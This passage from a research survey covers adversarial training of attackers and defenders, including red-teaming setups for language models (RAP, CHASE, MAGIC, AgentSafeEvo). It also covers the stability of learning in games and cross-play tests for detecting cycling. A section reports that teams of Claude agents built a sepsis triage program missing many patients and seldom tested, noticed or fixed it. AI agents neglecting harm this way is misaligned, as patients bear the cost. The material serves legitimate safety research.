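On average, Trident worsened the CAGE 4 defenders' returns by 628%. That percentage depends heavily on how close to zero each defence's return was at the start, but the losses were large in every case. The conventional attacker was much weaker in CAGE 4, and against H-MARL 4 it did worse than the scripted attacker. Good results against one learned attacker are therefore weak evidence that a defence will do well against another.

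The single defender in CyberWheel also lost more than 99% of its return, and the conventional attacker drove its return below zero, so teamwork does not explain these losses. The defenders more likely failed because they had trained against scripts and could not adapt, like the simulated runner that fell over when it met a new blocker. The comparison also does not favour one way of organising a team, since the two hierarchical defences had the best and worst returns against Trident. Masukawa and colleagues did not vary the number of defenders or retrain them against the new attacker, which would be the natural next experiment.

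### Diffusion of responsibility at work

People in groups sometimes fail to act because each assumes that someone else will. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this among language-model agents working in teams in *Aligning AI Teams*. The study did not involve adversarial training, since nobody attacked the teams and the agents did not learn between runs, but it is useful here because it measures idleness in agents that were all supposed to be cooperating.

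Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the given patients, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and saving money.

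The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable model tested), about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Each coder tended to stay within its own part of the job.

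Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the improvement in the share of sepsis cases caught, relative to the ordinary team and adjusted for the model used. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement, points | Remaining improvement, points |
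|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The lead seems to have helped mainly by getting someone to test and repair the program, while the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable approach across models. The group chat's average gain could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

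These adjusted figures do not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because runs in which agents tested the program may also have differed in other ways. The link was also weaker in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. In that task, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable remedy, though it still left the Opus 4.6 team 8 points behind a single agent.

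## Whether more learners make training unstable

Every extra learner keeps changing while the others are learning about it, so a larger population might never become stable. Theoretical results differ by the kind of game. Stable learning becomes rarer as players join if each player's payoff depends on what all the others do at once, but the number of learners matters much less if each episode pairs one attacker with one defender.

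### Cycling, chaos and noise

Training converges when further updates barely change the policies. Non-convergence is any failure to converge, including a steady drift away from equilibrium. In cycling, the policies keep returning to roughly where they were, as in rock-paper-scissors. In chaos, the policies never repeat, and two runs that start almost identically soon become very different. Researchers measure chaos by the average rate at which such runs separate, called the Lyapunov exponent.

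Cycling and chaos can both occur without any randomness. Noise occurs because each update relies on a limited number of randomly varying episodes, so the same policies would produce a slightly different update next time. Using four times as many episodes per update halves the typical random error, but it does not stop a cycle.

Chaos is harder to recognise. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, warn that chaos involving many strategies at once can be effectively indistinguishable from noise. Two runs that end in different places don't prove chaos, since they may have settled at different equilibria. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that chance effects in a finite population can also push it out of an equilibrium that is stable in noise-free models.

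### A spiral in the smallest game

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a game in which each player picks a single number. Let the defender pick x and the attacker y, with a return of xy for the defender and −xy for the attacker. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. At each step, both players move in the direction that raises their own return against the other's current number. With step size η, the updates are

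$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t$$

Squaring both and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), or about 1.005 when η is 0.1. Starting from x = y = 1, the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps, while the players circle the equilibrium a little over three times. The game has no noise, and the spiral is too regular to be chaotic.

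Suppose the defender meets n identical attackers equally often, as in RAP, so that its return is x times the average of their numbers. An attacker's best direction depends only on x, so all the attackers move by the same amount. Their average therefore moves as the single attacker did, and the spiral is unchanged. Attackers that start with different numbers stay as far apart as they began.

If each attacker's updates are only 1/n as large, because it plays only 1/n of the episodes, the growth per step falls to √(1 + 0.01/n). But one attacker with equally small updates would produce the same spiral, so the improvement comes from slower learning rather than from the number of attackers. Extra identical learners add neither help nor chaos here. (Many programs average over the episodes an agent has played, which keeps its updates full-sized but makes them noisier.)

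The result changes if the attackers all act at once and their effects add up, as when several winds push the robot. With n attackers, the defender's updates are then n times as large. The table compares these cases for ten attackers.

| Arrangement | Growth per step | Growth over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 0.5% | 2.7 times |
| Ten attackers averaged, full-size updates | 0.5% | 2.7 times |
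| Ten attackers averaged, updates a tenth as large | 0.05% | 1.1 times |
| Ten attackers added together, full-size updates | 4.9% | about 13,800 times |

Adding people can also destabilize congestion games, in which many people choose between two roads and each road gets slower as more people use it. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, explain that stability depends on the population's size multiplied by how strongly people respond to delays, so adding people has the same effect as making everyone react more strongly. When the roads are equally good, traffic settles if the product is at most 8 and keeps swinging back and forth if it is larger. When one road is better, a large enough product can produce chaos. Even then, the average split over time approaches the equilibrium.

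### Random games with many players

The main evidence that more players cause chaos comes from games with random payoffs. Galla and Farmer gave two players 50 moves each, drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ for every move i and updates it by

$$Q_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i+\sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,x'_j,\qquad x_i=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}$$

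Here Πᵢⱼ is the payoff of move i against the opponent's move j, and xᵢ and x′ⱼ are the probabilities of those moves. The memory parameter α sets how quickly a player forgets old results, and β sets how strongly it favours moves with high scores. The parameter Γ describes how the two players' payoffs are related, and is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated.

Learning usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When payoffs were nearly unrelated and memories were long, the strategies cycled or became chaotic. In the most complex example, a move's probability could stay as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become high.

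Learning can become chaotic even when each player has only two moves. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found cycles or simple chaos when the best responses form a loop and the players adapt too quickly. Such loops are common between attackers and defenders, because attackers respond to each new defence with a different attack.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the random games to p players. When payoffs are unrelated and the number of moves is very large, learning settles only if

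$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where e is about 2.72. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred. For any fixed memory and responsiveness, adding enough players with unrelated or opposed payoffs eventually makes learning unstable. In this sense, the stable region shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. A zero-sum game loses its protection too. With two players, any forgetting at all is enough for stability, but with three or more, too little forgetting leads to chaos.

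These results rely more on analysis than on simulation. A game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with only four moves each. In those small games, learning converged at somewhat lower values of α/β than the analysis predicted. They expect simulation and analysis to agree more closely as the number of moves grows, as they did with two players.

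### Why a population is a different kind of game

In a random game, changing one player's move can change everyone's payoff in a way that depends on all the other moves. But in RAP, an attacker's reward depends only on its own policy and the robot's, so other attackers affect it only by changing what the robot learns.

Suppose a defender and ten attackers have ten policies each. A random game would need 1.1 trillion payoffs, one for each of the 11 players in each of 10¹¹ outcomes. RAP needs only 100 numbers, one for each pairing of a defender policy with an attacker policy, because every attacker plays the same game against the defender.

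RAP is therefore a network of two-player games, with the defender in the middle and one link to each attacker. In such a network, each player uses one strategy against all its neighbours and receives the sum of the results. Drawing one opponent per episode gives an expected result equal to that sum divided by the number of opponents.

*Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, generalises the minimax theorem to such networks. If all the players' payoffs sum to zero, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a Nash equilibrium efficiently. Any number of players can also approach an equilibrium by learning separately, if each uses a no-regret method. Such a method ensures that, over a long run, a player does almost as well on average as it would have with the best single strategy in hindsight.

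One of their examples has several attackers and several defenders. Each evader picks an exit, and each inspector checks one exit in its own area. An evader wins a point if nobody checks its exit. Otherwise, the inspector responsible for that exit wins the point. The points always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting a constant makes the game zero-sum.

The guarantee covers each player's average strategy over time, not its latest one. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that under a standard model of learning, strategies in such networks can keep moving forever while their averages approach the equilibrium. The result still holds when some players' rewards are on a different scale, as in RAP, where an attacker receives the full negative return from its own episodes. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves a similar result for two players with two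 moves each, even if they never reduce their step sizes.

A player's average strategy can be very different from its latest one. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 steps, each player's average strategy was within 0.0025 of the equilibrium, but the latest strategy was always a single choice that an opponent could beat every time. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour, so to use the average strategy, researchers have to keep many saved copies and draw one per episode, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

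The agents' latest strategies can settle if the agents explore. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies a form of Q-learning in which an exploration rate keeps each agent trying moves that look worse. If every link in the network is a zero-sum game, any positive exploration rate leads to a single stable outcome, however many agents there are. That outcome is an approximate Nash equilibrium, and it moves closer to an exact one as the agents explore less.

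When the game between two players is not zero-sum, adding more opponents can make convergence harder. Suppose one defender plays the same such game against each of n attackers and adds up its rewards. The exploration rate that guarantees convergence then grows in proportion to √n, so it is four times as high with sixteen attackers as with one.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, tested how much the links between agents affect whether learning settles. In random networks where each agent had few neighbours, learning settled even with 200 agents and little exploration. They note that Sanders and colleagues had found that learning could fail with as few as five agents when every agent affected every other.

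Even a stable population can contain weak agents. Suppose one defender always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, and three attackers do the same. Every agent averages zero against the other side and cannot improve by switching to another move, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But an attacker that knows which defender it faces can beat it every time. The defenders are hard to exploit only as a mixture, so deploying one of them alone would be a mistake.

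A single defender facing several attackers does not have this problem. At equilibrium, all the attackers use their best attacks against it. If its worst-case payoff were lower than a max-min strategy guarantees, it could gain by switching to that strategy. This is a reason to train one defender against many attackers when only one defender will be deployed, provided that training approaches equilibrium.

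### What the guarantee leaves out

Real training breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the players adjust probabilities over a fixed list of strategies, with payoffs that depend linearly on those probabilities. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights in a much more complicated way, so no-regret learning is no longer guaranteed. Kalogiannis and colleagues point out that in general games of this complexity, finding even a local equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and gradient methods may need exponentially many steps. The same problem arises with a single attacker and defender, so it is not an argument against populations in particular.

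Attackers' and defenders' rewards also often don't sum to zero, for example when the attacker earns a bonus for keeping a request's original intent. Hussain and colleagues cite results showing that even small departures from a zero-sum game can keep learning from converging. Outside special classes of games, no-regret learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains an attacker against a tool-using AI agent, keeps the game zero-sum by making the attacker's reward the negative of the defender's average reward. Because the defender's reward includes usefulness, the attacker can also earn reward by stopping the defender from finishing its task.

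The pairwise network model also excludes most teams, because it treats a player's score as a sum of separate two-player contests. In the matching game with coins, two teammates scored only when both of their picks matched the adversary's, so their score could not be split this way. The same is true when two attackers each send half of a harmful request, because the effect on the chatbot depends on both halves together. The theorem for pairwise networks does not cover such games, and common gradient methods can fail even with two players on each side.

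Experiments with language models have not directly tested whether having more learners makes training unstable. In PRPO, for example, collapse was more common without replacements and the diversity bonus, but every run had four agents on each side.

### Making the learners steadier

The game with return xy shows what common remedies do. The table starts from x = y = 1 each time.

| Update rule | Change in distance per step | Distance from equilibrium after 200 steps |
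|---|---|---|
| Both players move at once, step size 0.1 | +0.5% | 3.83 |
| Both players move at once, step size 0.05 | +0.12% | 1.82 |
| Players take turns, step size 0.1 | No lasting change | Between 1.41 and 1.49 |
| Both look ahead, step size 0.1 | −0.5% | 0.52 |

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Part of the improvement comes only from slower training. After 400 half-size steps, the players have circled the equilibrium about as often as in the first row, and the distance is 2.33.

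When the players update in turn, the spiral becomes a closed loop, because the second player responds to the first player's new number instead of its old one. The latest numbers still never settle. Bailey (2021), in *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games*, proves that with alternating updates in zero-sum networks, the average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the upper bound on the error.

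Language-model training often uses a similar schedule. *CHASE* (2026) alternates between updating an attacker and a defender, and *MAGIC* freezes the attacker while the defender learns, then updates the attacker. Freezing one player gives the other a steady target, but freezing it for too long can make training unstable. If each player in the xy game takes k steps of size 0.1 before the other moves, they keep circling the equilibrium without spiralling away only while k is below 20. With 30 steps each, their distance from the equilibrium grows almost sevenfold every round. Real policies have limits, so they would swing between extremes instead.

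In the look-ahead method, each player takes a trial step, works out which way it would move from there, and applies that move from its original position. This makes the spiral turn inward. It also needs a second gradient estimate per update, which in reinforcement learning usually means playing more episodes. A variant avoids the second estimate by reusing the previous gradient. *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games* (Kadan and Fu, 2020) proves that gradient methods of this family can make the latest strategies settle in zero-sum networks, provided the payoffs have a suitably simple shape.

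*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains an AI agent against all earlier copies of its attacker to prevent cycling. The trained agent resisted more attacks and completed more tasks than the original model, but that comparison does not show how much training against the earlier copies contributed.

Training against past opponents reduces forgetting, but it does not necessarily help the latest policies settle. If each player in the xy game responds to the opponent's number from one step earlier, their distance from equilibrium eventually grows by 1.4% per step instead of 0.5%. This fits AlphaStar's results, in which agents that practised against past players forgot less but did not always become stronger than those trained by pure self-play. Mixing current and past opponents is a compromise between reducing forgetting and helping the latest policies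 settle.

The last remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Language-model training often uses one to keep a model close to its original version. In the xy game, let the reference be the starting point, x = y = 1, and let τ be the strength of the penalty. The defender's update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,[\,y_t-\tau(x_t-1)\,]$$

and the attacker's changes in the same way. With τ = 0.1, the players settle, but at a point 0.14 from the equilibrium. With τ = 1, they settle 1.0 away. A stronger penalty gives more stable training at the price of keeping the agents closer to where they started, including any weaknesses they had there.

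Moving the reference lets the players settle closer to the equilibrium. If they settle with τ = 0.1 and then use that point as their new reference, they next settle about 0.014 from the equilibrium, ten times closer. Garrido-Merchán describes regularised Nash dynamics, a method that uses a slowly moving reference in this way. The method is the basis of DeepNash, an AI that plays the board game Stratego.

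### Telling progress from cycling

Researchers cannot tell from the training reward whether any of these remedies worked. The reward measures the latest defender against the latest attacker, so it stays flat both when neither is learning and when both are improving at the same rate. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI's hide-and-seek paper, notes this ambiguity.

Reward can also stay flat while the policies get worse. Garrido-Merchán had two players learn rock-paper-scissors by steadily raising the probability of moves that did well. Over 2,000 steps, the first player's probability of playing rock fell from 0.40 to 0.14. The players' combined distance from equilibrium, where each move has a probability of one third, rose from 0.036 to 1.202. The return stayed near zero throughout because the two strategies were moving around together.

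*Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives examples of both kinds of error. In one, the agents earned the expected average reward but were far from equilibrium and easy to exploit. In another, the reward had not fully settled even though the agents had learned a nearly optimal policy.

A cross-play table distinguishes these cases by showing how saved attackers perform against saved defenders from different points in training. The tables below use invented attack success rates for three copies of each, numbered from oldest to newest.

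| Attacker | Progress: defender 1 | Progress: defender 2 | Progress: defender 3 | Cycling: defender 1 | Cycling: defender 2 | Cycling: defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The training reward comes only from attacker-defender pairs at the same point in training, which score 50% every time in both runs. In the run with progress, each new defender resists every old attacker better than the previous defender did. In the cycling run, defender 3 has learned to stop attacker 2 but loses to attacker 1, which defender 2 could resist.

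Saving copies at regular intervals can hide the cycle. The players in the xy game take about 63 steps to circle the equilibrium, so copies saved every 63 steps would all lie in nearly the same direction from it. Saving copies at irregular intervals avoids this. The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of copies, since ten copies of each side make 100 pairings.

A test that needs less compute scores every new agent against a fixed set of old opponents. Scores that repeatedly rise and fall suggest cycling, though repeated measurements are needed to rule out noise. The opponents need to have different weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a perfect opponent couldn't be used to detect cycling, because every policy scores zero on average against it. The opponents should also be kept out of training, or the agents may learn to beat them in particular.

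Both tests can miss weaknesses that no saved opponent exploits. GPT-Red's attackers improved steadily in cross-play, but that did not show how well its defenders would do against an attacker trained from scratch. To estimate how exploitable a defender is, researchers have to freeze it and train new attackers against it. If they repeat this at several points in the run, with the same amount of attacker training each time, they can see whether the defender is becoming harder to beat.

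Training a new attacker against the defender is the most informative test and usually takes the most compute. It can still make the defender look more robust than it is, because the new attacker may fail for lack of a training signal or, as in Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag experiments, get worse as it trains longer. Training several attackers from different starting points and scoring the defender against the best saved copy from any run reduces that risk.
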